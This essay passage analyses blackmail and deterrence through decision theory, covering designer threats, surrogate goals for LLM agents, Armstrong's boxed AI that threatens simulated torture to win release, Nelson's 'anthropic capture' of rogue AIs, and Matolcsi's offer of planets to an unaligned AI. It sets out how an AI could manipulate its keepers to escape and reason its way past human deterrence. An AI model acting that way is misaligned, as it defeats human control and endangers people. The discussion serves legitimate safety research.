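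If you follow functional decision theory, learning that a blackmailer designed you can be a reason to refuse her when you would have paid a stranger. But her having designed you matters only if it shows that she predicts you more accurately than you had thought, and it may not. Someone who writes a chess program may be unable to foresee its next move, though he could always run a copy of the program and watch.

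However, a designer also chooses your dispositions, which makes refusing less effective. In discussing which agents do best over a lifetime, Schwarz asks what an engineer would build if he wanted his agent to do well. Soares and Fallenstein similarly recommend building agents that refuse. But a designer who plans to blackmail her own creation wants an agent that gives in. She could build one that follows CDT, or one too timid to refuse anybody. If she foresees that a design will refuse her, she can change it, whereas a stranger can only choose whether to threaten you.

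The designer might have reasons to use threats instead of building creatures that gladly give her their money. She may need them to love money so that they work hard to earn it, or they may learn from experience and come to want things she can't control. A threat from your designer is some evidence that she didn't settle everything about you in advance. It is also evidence that she expects you to pay, but as with Prometheus, a prediction that you will do something isn't a reason to do it.

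A designer could also get money from some creatures without threatening them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a letter about termites that can be adapted to this case. In the adapted version, your designer knows whether she built you with a defect that will cost $1,000,000 to treat. She writes that she has sent you the letter because exactly one of two things is true: you are healthy and will pay her $1,000, or you have the defect and won't pay. She is honest and predicts you perfectly. Followers of EDT pay, because paying would prove that they are healthy. Followers of CDT and FDT don't pay, because paying has no effect on whether they have the defect.

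If the designer had instead given the defect only to those she predicted wouldn't pay, she would be like Newcomb's predictor. A follower of FDT would then pay, but a follower of CDT still wouldn't.

### An example with made-up numbers

An example with made-up numbers makes it easier to compare the effects of prediction and design. Suppose existing is worth 100 to you, never existing is worth 0, and doing what your designer demands would make you worse off by 30. She always builds a creature that would comply, but has only a probability r of building one that would refuse. She never punishes creatures that refuse.

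Judged before creation, a disposition to comply is worth 70 and a disposition to refuse is worth 100r, so you should refuse only if r is above 0.7. It might be high because the designer needs all the workers she can get, or low because she can easily find a more obedient design. If you think never existing is no loss, r doesn't matter. You compare 70 with 100 and refuse, however unlikely she was to build you.

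Now suppose that each refuser the designer builds has a probability q of receiving a punishment with a harm of 60. Refusing is then worth r × (100 − 60q). If q is one third, this is 80r, so you should refuse only if r is above 0.875. If q is one half or more, refusing is worth at most 70 even if she builds every refuser, so you never do better by refusing. Someone who thinks that never existing is no loss compares 70 with 100 − 60q, and refuses if q is below one half. This is the simple rule for complying, with a harm of 60 and a cost of 30.

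So far r and q have been separate, but both may depend on how well the designer predicts. Suppose that she always recognises a complier, but mistakes 1 percent of refusers for compliers. She threatens only creatures she expects to comply, and if one refuses she always carries out the threat. She may build every design, or only the ones she expects to comply:

| | Value of complying | Value of refusing |
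|---|---|---|
| She builds everyone | 70 | 99.4 |
| She builds only expected compliers, and never existing counts as 0 | 70 | 0.4 |
| She builds only expected compliers, and never existing doesn't count | 70 | 40 |

If she builds everyone, a refuser has only a 1 percent chance of being threatened and loses 0.6 on average, so refusing is worth 99.4. If she builds only those she expects to comply, a refuser has a 1 percent chance of existing, with a life worth 40, so refusing is worth 0.4. Suppose her predictions improve, and she mistakes only one refuser in a thousand for a complier. The value of refusing then rises to 99.94 if she builds everyone, and falls to 0.04 if she builds only expected compliers. Better prediction makes refusers less likely to be threatened in the first case and less likely to exist in the second.

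In the last row, leaving never existing out of the calculation no longer favours refusing, which may be surprising. This designer builds refusers only by mistake, and she threatens and punishes all of them, so they would have been better off complying. This assumes that she carries out her threats. Once she finds she has built a refuser, punishing it has a downside for her and no benefit, unless others are watching. If she backs down more than half the time, the refusers who exist do better than the compliers.

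### Giving in some of the time

Refusing every threat is very harmful when a threatener has made a mistake. A 2024 proposal would reduce this harm by having the target give in at random, with a probability just low enough that the threatener expects to gain nothing by making the threat.

The proposal's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If neither swerves, each gets −100. If one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 5, and if both swerve, each gets 0. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, for an average of 2 each, which is the fair outcome under the proposal. But suppose the other driver has committed himself to going straight. If you swerve with probability x, he gets 5x − 100(1 − x) on average, which is less than 2 as long as x is below 102/105, or about 97.1 percent. So you swerve 97 percent of the time. He then averages 1.85, less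 than he would have averaged from the coin toss. You average −3.97, which is worse than the −1 you would get by always swerving but much better than the −100 you would get by never swerving.

The same method works for blackmail. Let D be what the threatener gains if you pay, and C what he loses if you don't. He expects to lose by threatening you if your probability of paying is below C/(C + D). That threshold is 150/250, or 60 percent, for the market virus, and just over 99.9 percent for mechanical blackmail. If you pay 99.9 percent of the time, a blackmail letter costs you $1,999 on average and costs the blackmailer $1.

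This makes Schwarz's objection much weaker, since deciding at random costs you, on average, only $999 more than paying, while refusing outright costs $999,000 more. He could still say that if your random choice is to refuse, you should ignore it and pay.

The method requires knowing roughly what the threatener stands to gain and lose. If you have no idea, the proposal is to refuse outright. Critics have pointed out that threateners can make resolutions too. You resolve to give in 97 percent of the time whatever the other driver does, so that he will toss the coin, but he can resolve to go straight whatever you do, so that you will always swerve. It isn't clear why he should give up his resolution rather than you giving up yours.

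A designer who can predict how your random choice will come out can threaten you only when it will come out as "pay". Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a truly random coin from a process that looks random to the person using it but that a good enough predictor could foresee. If your designer built the part of you that makes random choices, it may well be the second kind.

The other difficulty is that a designer who makes creatures only to extort them won't make you if she expects to gain nothing from threatening you, whereas a stranger with the same expectation will leave you alone. Whether this should worry you depends, once again, on whether never existing is a loss.

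### Surrogate goals

Designers more often want their creations to resist threats, because someone else may threaten an agent to pressure the person it works for. They could build the agent to refuse, but someone who threatens it anyway may then carry out the threat and do a lot of damage. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested a way to make refused threats harmless when carried out.

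In their example, Bob has handed some of his business decisions to an AI agent. Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can prepare for this by giving the agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to attract threats. He might make it care just as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which would cost her the same and be just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed.

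Alice has to believe that the agent cares equally about the adverts and the burning of the money. Even then, she has no reason to prefer burning the money, so Bob might also make the agent slightly less willing to give in over the adverts. Unlike a policy of refusing, a surrogate goal leaves Alice no worse off. Bob also doesn't need to work out how likely she is to threaten him.

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to get language models to respond to threats of burning money as they would to ordinary threats. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner that it will spread damaging rumours unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the model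 gave in.

They first had to adjust how the models responded to threats in general. Some seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as much as to real ones. So the researchers wrote instructions that made the responses more varied and discouraged giving in to pointless threats. Then they compared four methods:

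- They explained surrogate goals to the model and asked it to adopt one.
- They fine-tuned a model, meaning that they trained it further on examples of the responses they wanted.
- They asked the model, in three separate conversations, to decide whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, to translate any such threat into the ordinary one, and to respond to the result.
- They used the same three steps, but with a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

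In the three-step methods, the model that finally responds receives only an ordinary threat, so it can't treat the threat less seriously because nobody will get hurt. Fine-tuning matched the responses to ordinary threats most closely, with the three-step method a close second. Simply asking the model did much worse. With GPT-3.5, however, the three-step method produced usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios because the model refused to translate so many threats.

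A surrogate goal should also leave the agent's other behaviour unchanged. Bob wouldn't want his agent to spend his money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The researchers tested this with 1,216 scenarios where someone could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. By their rough estimate, the three-step method changed a model's probability of stepping in by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points. Simply asking the model changed it by a little over 5 points if the model reasoned in writing first, and by more than 10 if it didn't. Asking also greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, mostly because it refused more questions. The other methods had little or no effect on test scores.

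The researchers therefore favour the three-step method. Their experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones. They also tested only how the agent responds to threats. Nobody had to choose which threat to make, so it is not yet known whether real threateners would switch to burning money. It may also be hard to say what counts as the same response when an agent can do more than give in or refuse. For example, Bob's agent could answer hostile adverts with friendly ones, but there is no obvious equivalent when Alice burns her own money.

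A designer who wanted to blackmail her own creation could build a creature that dreads the burning of a single banknote as much as its own death, and then threaten to burn one. Because she chooses what the creature fears, she can make the harm h enormous while losing little by carrying out the threat, which makes the threat easier to believe. A stranger has to find something the creature already fears, and he may lose a lot by carrying out his threat. By the simple rule, the creature would have a strong reason to comply with its designer. But it would have the same reason to comply with any stranger who learned about its fear and could burn a banknote.

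## A boxed AI that says it is simulating you

A threat can exploit the idea of a creator even if you have no good evidence that anyone made you. In 2010 the researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI much cleverer than its builders. They don't trust it, so they keep it on a sealed computer that can only print text on a crude screen. It has twenty seconds to persuade you to press a button that would release it, and it fails. As you are about to leave, it says that unless you let it out, it will make several million perfect, conscious copies of you inside the computer and torture each for what will feel like a thousand years.

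If you were selfish, you could ignore this threat, because the copies would suffer and you wouldn't. But the AI adds that it will put each copy in exactly the situation you were in five minutes ago, replay your experiences since then, and torture only the copies that refuse to release it. Then it asks how certain you are that you are outside the box.

One reader replied that the AI was still waiting for his answer, so it couldn't have made any copies yet, and he couldn't be one. But a copy that the AI makes tomorrow will remember the same conversation and can reason the same way. *The Hour I First Believed*, an essay that calls the idea "simulation capture", avoids the reader's objection by having the AI say it made the copies five minutes ago.

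The AI can't touch anyone outside the computer, so it has power over you only if it made you. You thought people like you had made the AI, and it wants you to wonder whether it made you. Even if it made you, it copied your dispositions from somebody else rather than choosing them.

### Counting the copies

Suppose you are sure that the AI is telling the truth and has made a million simulated copies of you. Then 1,000,001 people are reading its message, and you can't tell from your experience which of them you are. If you are equally likely to be any of them, the probability that you are a copy is 1,000,000/1,000,001, or about 99.9999 percent.

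Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, had already defended this equal split. Dr. Evil, safe in his base on the moon, gets a message from people who say they have made a duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of the base. They say they will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should surrender.

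In Elga's argument, researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads. If it lands heads, they wake only Al, and if it lands tails, they wake only the duplicate. Elga thinks that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads a 10 percent chance. It follows that being Al and being the duplicate were equally likely before anyone woke. A sceptic can reply that waking up tells you nothing about the coin only if the two were equally likely, which is what Elga set out to prove. Weatherson (2005) objects in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that principles like Elga's usually treat uncertainty, where you don't know the odds, as if it were risk, where you do.

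The AI doesn't need an exactly equal split, though, as long as you think it likely enough that you are a copy. How likely depends on what you would lose by releasing it. A copy who presses the button escapes the torture and frees nobody. The original who presses it releases a dangerous AI that may kill her. Let h, the harm of the torture, be 100, let d, the original's loss from releasing the AI, be 1,000, and let m be the probability that you are a copy. If the AI always carries out its threat, your expected loss is m × h if you refuse and (1 − m) × d if you release it. Under the simple rule, everyone who complied lost d, but here only the original does.

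If you are certain that the million copies exist, refusing costs about 100 and releasing the AI costs about 0.001. A self-interested listener should press the button, and should do so even if d were 99 million. But if c is your credence that the copies exist, m is c × 1,000,000/1,000,001, which is almost exactly c:

| Credence that the copies exist | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of releasing |
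|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0.001 |
| 95% | 95 | 50 |
| 50% | 50 | 500 |
| 1% | 1 | 990 |

You should release the AI only if c is above about 91 percent. If d were 10, the threshold would be about 9 percent. On this calculation, the AI gains very little by claiming to have made more copies, because even a trillion copies can't raise m above c.

### Why the claim is weak evidence

All these stories depend on the message being true. Dr. Evil knows that the people threatening him never send false or misleading messages. Armstrong asked readers to suppose they knew from the AI's design that it was trustworthy, and *The Hour I First Believed* specifies that the AI is telling the truth. Without that condition, an AI that wanted to get out might make the same claim whether or not it had made any copies.

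Suppose that before the AI spoke, you thought there was one chance in a thousand that it had made copies of you. Suppose also that there was a 90 percent chance it would say so if it had, and a 50 percent chance it would say so if it hadn't. By Bayes' theorem, its message raises your estimate that it has made copies to 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.4995), or a little under 0.2 percent.

A one-in-a-thousand chance may be too high an estimate. The AI has only exchanged text with you, and one reader compared reconstructing a person from small talk to squeezing a film into a few hundred bytes. The AI would also have to run a million copies of you at once, each about three billion times faster than real life, to fit a thousand years of torture into ten seconds.

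If you are a copy, the AI may have invented everything you know about computers. If it did, it may have invented the rest of your memories too, and there may be no original whom you resemble. Elga avoids this problem by assuming that Dr. Evil's enemies can copy memories but can't make them up.

Finding the AI persuasive isn't much evidence either. As another reader pointed out, an AI that could run millions of copies of you could try a different speech on each and then use whichever one worked. (It would have had to make copies to do this, but an AI that was simply good at persuading people could sound just as convincing.)

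### What would justify a higher credence

Carlsmith examines simulation arguments of this kind in his thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022). He imagines a scientist who has built a machine that scans anyone in a certain white room. She is in the room, about to press a button that will create nine simulated people with exactly her experiences. He thinks it natural for her to be about 90 percent confident that she is one of the nine. She might object that the simulations will run on laptops next door, while she is in the white room, but all nine would think the same.

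The scientist has good reason to believe the copies exist, because she remembers building the scanner. Carlsmith contrasts this with cases in which someone wakes up in a white room and reads a sign saying that most people in rooms like hers are simulated. If the sign is true, the person reading it is probably simulated. But she first has to decide whether to believe it, and if it is false, she has no particular reason to think she is simulated.

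Someone listening to the boxed AI is more like the person reading the sign. To be more like the scientist, she would need evidence from a source other than the AI, such as a hospital's record that it had scanned her brain in detail and stored the scan on the AI's computer.

A general argument that we live in a simulation would do little to support the boxed AI's claim. Carlsmith reports that Chalmers puts the probability that we do above 25 percent, and that Bostrom once seemed to put it at about a third. Thomas (2024) argues in *Simulation Expectation* that we are much more likely to be in a simulation than not. But if someone is simulating the whole twenty-first century, the boxed AI is probably just another program inside the simulation, with no more power over you than it would have in an unsimulated world. You could be 99 percent sure that somebody was simulating you and still give almost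 no credence to this AI's claim that it is the one doing so.

*The Simulation Argument FAQ*, a companion to Bostrom's paper, says that if only a very small fraction of people like us were simulated, we would need specific evidence to seriously suspect that we are. The AI offers its message as such evidence, but the message's reliability depends on the AI's honesty.

Carlsmith also criticises an earlier version of Thomas's argument. Suppose you accept that "the AI made a million copies and I am the original" must be a million times less likely than "the AI made a million copies and I am one of them". You could satisfy this by becoming nearly certain either that you are a copy or that there are no copies. The second seems more reasonable if, before the AI spoke, you were confident that you were outside the box.

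The self-indication assumption would make the threat much stronger. Under this assumption, you should favour a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people who would be in your situation if it were true. If c is now your credence before this adjustment, and N is the number of copies, the probability that you are a copy is cN/(cN + 1). With a million copies and a c of one in a million, this probability is one half. The AI could then overcome your doubts by claiming to run more copies.

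Carlsmith has some sympathy for this assumption, but he worries that this kind of reasoning is an "epistemic Pascal's mugging", in which a big enough number overwhelms any amount of ordinary evidence. You can resist by giving the claim a lower starting probability as the number rises, which seems sensible when the AI can easily claim a larger number.

### Ignoring blackmail and accepting trades

An early reply to Armstrong was that you should ignore blackmail but accept trades that benefit both sides. As in the last case, the policy argument for ignoring blackmail is that an AI has no reason to threaten you if it can predict that you will refuse. The person who suggested the rule admitted not knowing how to derive it from a decision theory.

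The rule is also hard to apply. Suppose an AI is torturing a billion beings and offers to stop if you do it a favour. Another reader said that this is blackmail if the AI started the torture to pressure you, but a trade if it started because it enjoys torture. The victims suffer just as much either way, and you may be unable to find out why it started. An AI could even make itself enjoy torture to have something to trade.

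One proposal was to compare the AI's offer with what would have happened if each side had ignored the other. A critic answered that decision theory doesn't single out this baseline, and that you could describe an offer to make 100 paperclips as a threat to make 900 fewer than the maker might have. The baseline still seems useful for the original person, who would have gone home unharmed if the AI had left her alone. It is less useful for a copy, which would never have existed if the AI hadn't been trying to influence the original.

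Even a clear distinction between blackmail and trade might not keep the AI in its box. Suppose that instead of threatening to torture copies that refuse, the AI promises a reward worth 100 to every copy that presses the button. Releasing it now brings an expected gain of m × 100, where before it avoided an expected loss of m × 100, so the comparison with (1 − m) × d is the same. Someone who ignored all blackmail might still accept this offer, because it would look like an excellent trade to anyone who believed in the copies.

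### Whether a copy's choice matters

Other readers pointed out that a simulated copy can't release the AI, because its button isn't connected to anything. So you may as well decide as if you were outside the box, where the AI can't hurt you.

This is a good reply if you care only about the outside world. It doesn't work for a selfish listener, because if she is a copy, her choice determines whether the AI tortures her. Her button does nothing else in that case, so she loses little by pressing it.

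Someone who cares about everyone has a different problem. If all the copies reason as she does, refusing means that a million people are each tortured for a thousand years, a billion years in total, while complying releases an AI that may kill everybody. One reader argued that the copies should have a say and would choose to suffer to save the world. They might at first, but it is hard to believe they would still agree after a century.

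### Whether the AI would carry out the torture

Once the original has refused, torturing copies won't get the AI out, so it would do better to use its computing time on another plan. The original also can't check whether the copies exist, so the AI could make the threat without creating any. This is a reason to lower both c and t, the chance that the AI would carry out its threat. The expected loss from refusing is m × t × h. At a credence of 95 percent and a t of one half, that is 47.5, compared with 50 for releasing the AI, so refusing is better.

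The AI might say that it has already bound itself to torture anyone who refuses. But it would have to convince you of this, and one reader asked why you would inspect its code when you would be better off if it couldn't bind itself. Someone answered that the AI might also have bound itself to torture anyone who refused to look. But you would have to believe in that second commitment without looking. If you knew that the AI never lied, you could take its word for both commitments, so the threat again depends on its honesty.

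Many readers said they would switch the machine off, which would end the torture. That might be too late if the AI had already predicted their choice and finished the torture.

A more elaborate suggestion was to counter the AI's copies with your own. You resolve that if you ever control a friendly superintelligence, you will have it make far more copies of you in this same situation and give a blissful life to each one that refuses. This would make you a rival to the AI, like the god who favours sceptics. But your future copies are no easier to believe in than the AI's, and a small chance of a thousand years of torture might still outweigh a much larger chance of bliss.

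### Why the AI can't prove that it made you

The being in the opening example showed its power by changing the colour of your eyes. The boxed AI could do the same to any copy it simulates, but a copy who saw this happen would know she was a copy, and pressing her button wouldn't free the AI. The AI needs to influence the original, whose eyes it can't change, so it has to leave the copies' eyes unchanged and hope the original can't tell whether she is a copy.

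One reader proposed telling the AI to hurt him for a minute, and promising to release it if it succeeded and delete it if it failed. But an AI that wanted its simulated copies of him to keep matching the original would do nothing, so even if he felt no pain, he couldn't be sure he was outside the simulation.

A proven creator could point to a sealed letter or other evidence that didn't depend on its word. In Armstrong's case, the only evidence of creation is the AI's own statement, and the AI benefits if the original person believes it, even though the AI didn't create her.

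Outside evidence could still count against the AI's claim. Suppose you check the computer's power meter, which the AI can't tamper with from inside the box, and see that the machine is nearly idle. If the AI were running a million exact copies of you, the original and all the copies would see a high reading. A low reading therefore means there are no such copies, or the AI has not reproduced the original's experiences as it said it would.

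## Humans who threaten an AI with simulation

The boxed AI in Armstrong's story tried to make a person doubt whether she was outside the computer. Rolf Nelson had proposed in 2007, three years earlier, that people raise the same doubt in an AI.

Nelson asked readers of a mailing list to imagine two futures. In the first, people build a friendly AI in 2040, one that wants what is good for them, and all is well. In the second, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out the answer to some calculation to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the Earth into a computer for this purpose, and everyone will die as a side effect. Suppose you can do nothing now to make the first future more likely. Nelson thought you could still make a public promise about what you would do if it came about:

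1. In about 2050, you will ask the friendly AI to copy the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals, beliefs and observations.
2. You will run the copy until it believes it is about to decide whether to destroy humanity.
3. If it tries to, you will switch it off, and it will never finish its calculation.
4. If it rewrites itself to be friendly instead, you will let it finish the calculation in some harmless way.

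A real rogue AI that has read the whole internet will know about the promise. It can't tell whether it is the real one in 2040 or the copy in 2050, so it may spare humanity in case it is the copy.

The AI already knows that people designed it. If it is real, they have lost control of it, like the builder whose computer a thief stole. If it is a simulated copy, they can switch it off at any time. Proof that humans made it would therefore not help it decide what to do. It needs to know whether they still have power over it, and Nelson's promise is meant to keep it from ruling that out.

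Nelson also suggested a second promise, for people who couldn't think of a good first one. In 2050 they would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best if they had made it in 2007, and then act as if they had made it. Bostrom later discussed the general idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it "anthropic capture", which the EA Forum defines as a way of controlling an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation and so tries to do what its simulators will reward.

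### What the proposal assumes

The threat works only if the AI thinks it reasonably likely that it is a copy. Let w be the AI's estimate of the probability that people succeeded in building a friendly AI, and suppose they then run N copies. If the AI accepts the self-indication assumption, it weights each outcome by the number of AIs in its position, and its probability of being a copy is wN/(wN + 1 − w). If w is 0.1, this probability is 0.1 with one copy and about 0.92 with 100. If the AI rejects the assumption, the probability stays at 0.1 however many copies people run.

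A reader on LessWrong objected in 2010 that nobody could simulate every possible rogue AI, because there are too many things one might want to calculate, such as large prime numbers, the digits of pi, or some constant that matters only to a few mathematicians. Another reader answered that a random sample would be enough. Suppose a billion designs are equally likely to be the one that goes rogue, and the friendly AI copies 100 of them. Each design then has a one in ten million chance of being copied and had a one in a billion chance of being the AI that really took over. An AI of any given design would still have a probability of about 0.92 of being a copy, as long as the friendly AI samples from the right designs.

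For the threat to work, the AI must also be unable to tell that it is a copy. Simulating a whole world convincingly might take more computing power than anyone will ever have, and a very clever AI might notice small mistakes. It might also work out that its universe doesn't allow such detailed simulations, and conclude that it was probably real. The usual reply is that the simulation doesn't need to be as detailed as reality, because the AI has never experienced reality and doesn't know how much detail to expect. The simulators could even edit its memory whenever it noticed a mistake. Monitoring and editing the AI would be much harder than running a physics program and leaving it alone. But the AI can't reliably estimate how hard any of this would be, because a simulated AI can only study simulated physics.

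The third assumption is that the AI can achieve its goal inside a simulation. A paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an AI with a pointless goal, wants there to be as many paperclips as possible, but it may not count simulated ones. In that case, it will reason that nothing it does matters if it is simulated, and that it should destroy humanity if it isn't. The defender of random sampling conceded this and agreed that Nelson's threat works only on an AI with a goal it can finish, such as calculating a fixed number of digits.

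In *Message to Any Future AI*, written for AIs to read, Turchin (2021) adds that a rogue AI may not believe that a friendly AI will exist in 2050, or that Nelson will have access to it. Turchin's own version, which doesn't depend on Nelson, gives a rogue AI dozens of independent reasons to spend perhaps a millionth of its resources on behaving benevolently, including the possibility that simulators of some kind are testing it. He guesses that publishing the text raised humanity's chance of survival by about one percent.

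### Even odds of being simulated

One reader in the 2010 discussion put numbers on the AI's choice. It can cooperate, by sparing humanity, or defect:

| | If it is real | If it is simulated | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Defect | +50 | −100 | −25 |

At even odds of being simulated, the AI should cooperate, because cooperating has the better average outcome whenever the probability of simulation is above 6/17, or about 35 percent.

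The reader was replying to someone who said she would always answer such a threat with "Bring on the torture!" She thought that only the real version of her could affect what mattered, and that her simulated selves would agree and gladly suffer for the group. The reader suggested that this amounts to giving simulated outcomes less weight. At even odds of being simulated, if those outcomes count for a thousandth as much as real ones, cooperating averages about −5 and defecting about +25, so the AI should defect. Cooperation wins at those odds only if simulated outcomes count for at least 55 percent as much as real ones. Running more copies can offset the discount, because even at a thousandth, the AI should cooperate if it is more than about 99.8 percent sure that it is simulated.

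How much an AI should discount what happens in a simulation depends on what it wants. A simulated copy of Nelson's AI that finished its calculation would have done so on a real computer and found the right answer, so it is hard to see why an AI that only wanted the answer would discount that at all. The woman who would accept torture replied that such a goal might turn out to mean something physical, such as storing the answer in a particular medium, and that an AI with exactly the right sort of goal was "the corner case of a corner case". She may be right that few rogue AIs would have one, but her own attitude suits someone with a cause to win in the outside world, which Nelson's AI does not have.

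### Ignoring threats first

Another commenter thought the AI could defeat the threat by committing first. Before looking at the outside world, it would rewrite itself so that it couldn't understand such threats. People who later simulated it would find the change already made. Someone replied that people could resolve to carry out the threat anyway. The AI might then foresee this and decide not to rewrite itself.

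A third reader worked out when an AI should make itself deaf to the threat if people did carry it out. Let Pb be the probability that the AI completes its calculation if it turns the Earth into a computer, Pg the probability that it completes it without doing so, and Pn the probability that it isn't simulated. A deaf AI turns the Earth into a computer. It succeeds with probability Pb if it is real and always fails if it is simulated, so its overall chance of success is Pb × Pn. An AI that heeds the threat and spares humanity succeeds with probability Pg. So the AI should deafen itself only if Pb × Pn is greater than Pg.

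Suppose Pb is 0.99 and Pg is 0.90. The AI should then deafen itself only if Pn is above 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. If it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is simulated, it should deafen itself, because 0.99 × 0.95 is about 0.94, but at 20 percent it should not, because 0.99 × 0.80 is about 0.79. The threat can work even when the AI thinks it is probably not simulated, because this AI doesn't need the Earth very much. If people were likely to switch it off unless it killed them, Pg might be only 0.5, and it would spare them only if it thought the chance that it was simulated was above about 49 percent.

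The reader concluded that nobody should build an AI that doesn't believe the simulation argument. But the calculation assumes that people would simulate AIs they know will ignore the threat, even though doing so can't change what those AIs do. If people wouldn't simulate them, an AI that ignored the threat could be certain that it was real and would have a 0.99 chance of success, compared with 0.90 for one that heeded it. Each side does best by committing first, and as with the drivers in Chicken, it is not obvious which should back down.

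An AI that learned to think by reading the internet, as current language models did, may well have read Nelson's proposal before it could commit to ignoring the threat. If so, an AI that follows CDT would be too late to protect itself by committing first. One that follows FDT could still ignore the threat, for the same reason that it refuses retro blackmail from someone who already has its code.

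Nelson thought people would have to be lucky for his proposal to work, but that it might be worth trying given what was at stake. His blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) notes that Elga had made a similar argument about Dr. Evil and wasn't entirely comfortable with his own conclusion. Nelson guessed that Elga wouldn't really surrender. Earlier that month, on the same blog, Nelson had listed six ways in which an AI could be "deterrence-proof". It might destroy the world before it considered simulations. Its reasoning might depart from the rules of probability and lead it to reject the idea. Its programmers might have written in an axiom that its world is real, because they believed theirs was. If it had evolved, it might have acquired the same axiom because acting on it was useful. It might follow EDT and make very many simulated copies of itself. Or its goals might refer only to things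 outside any simulation, or include a rule against letting anyone manipulate it.

### Offering planets

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) replaces the threat with a reward. Suppose humanity builds an AI that shares its values, then settles a large part of the universe. Matolcsi proposes that people then use a small fraction of their resources to simulate civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. In each simulation where an AI takes over, they watch what it does next.

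The humans want the AI to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave people unharmed, and rewrite itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does, they reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, they stop it, and at best it gets a computer to run on.

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word, so it would have no practical reason to keep a bargain. Under Matolcsi's plan, the AI has to bind itself by rewriting itself before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it later becomes certain that it is not in one, it can take the rest of the universe, but it can no longer harm the people on Earth.

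Because the planets are real, the plan also works on a paperclip maximiser, which can turn them into real paperclips. The maximiser gives up one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated. If m is its probability of being simulated, it should accept when 10m > 1 − m, that is, when m is above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

Matolcsi would adjust the reward to the AI's conduct. He would deduct planets in proportion to how many people it killed while taking over, give it only two if it left just a small population alive, and add ten for improvements to the Earth that its inhabitants didn't mind. He admits that the deductions wouldn't restrain an AI in a hurry, because losing a few planets would hardly matter if destroying a country made the AI slightly more likely to win control of the universe.

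An AI that leaves people alone may also lose more than the Earth. Turning the whole planet into a factory might be the fastest way to settle the universe, and distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for alien civilisations that might get to some of it first, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million per year. He thinks enough people care about their families' survival to give up several times that much.

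### Soares's objections

Matolcsi was answering an essay in which Nate Soares argued that people can't expect a rogue AI to leave them anything out of goodwill. Soares said a paperclip maximiser would spare them only if it expected to end up with more paperclips, so someone must be able and willing to give it enough in return. He added that people today couldn't build a simulation that would fool a superintelligence, and that they couldn't get half the universe by offering less than half. Matolcsi accepts all of this. In his plan, people far in the future with vast resources run the simulations, and they ask for one planet and give ten in return.

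Soares also saw no particular reason to think that simulators would reward an AI for being kind to humans. Matolcsi replies that the AI will consider who would want to simulate Earth just as it was building advanced AI, and that the descendants of a civilisation like ours are obvious candidates. There are other possible candidates, though, and competing simulators could want something else.

In comments, Soares questioned whether the survivors would have enough to offer. He imagined the offers coming from other branches of history, which exist on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If controlling AI is too hard for us, people fail in nearly every branch that starts from the present, and hardly anyone is left to offer anything. This could be the case even if you give humanity a 20 percent chance of success, because your estimate might reflect uncertainty about how hard the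 problem is. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, the survivors couldn't secure a single star for the losers even by offering everything they had.

Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible on average across all these worlds, and a fraction w of them succeed. If it spares humanity, it gives up a planet in each of the others. To make up for that, each successful world must hand out more than (1 − w)/w planets in total. This threshold is 4 planets if w is 20 percent, about a million if w is one in a million, and about 4 × 10²² if w is the chance of 75 coin tosses all landing heads.

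Matolcsi answers that success need not depend on the last few years. A history that separated from ours 200 years ago might contain people who are similar enough to us to make the same plan but much better at building AI. Soares replies that the further back you go, the more doomed civilisations there are for the survivors to rescue. Another post, *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, drops the assumption that the simulators had trouble with AI. Any side in a conflict that feared complete defeat might want to test whether the strong spare the weak. That makes it more likely that some simulator would reward mercy, but the AI knows much less about who its simulator is.

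An AI that maximises expected paperclips would value one simulation that gives it ten million planets as much as a million simulations that give it ten each. Soares therefore thought the simulations added nothing, and that the deal was simply a trade between worlds. Matolcsi agreed about this kind of AI, but thought the first AI to take over might reason more as people do, and give more weight to probably being in a simulation. Dividing the same planets among a million simulations would take few extra resources and might persuade both kinds of AI.

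They also disagreed about whether the survivors would simulate the right AIs. Soares said that survivors would struggle to work out whether the AI that had killed everyone elsewhere wanted, say, paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replied that they don't need to know, because a simulated AI that wants corkscrews can influence a real one that wants paperclips, as long as neither can tell whether it is real.

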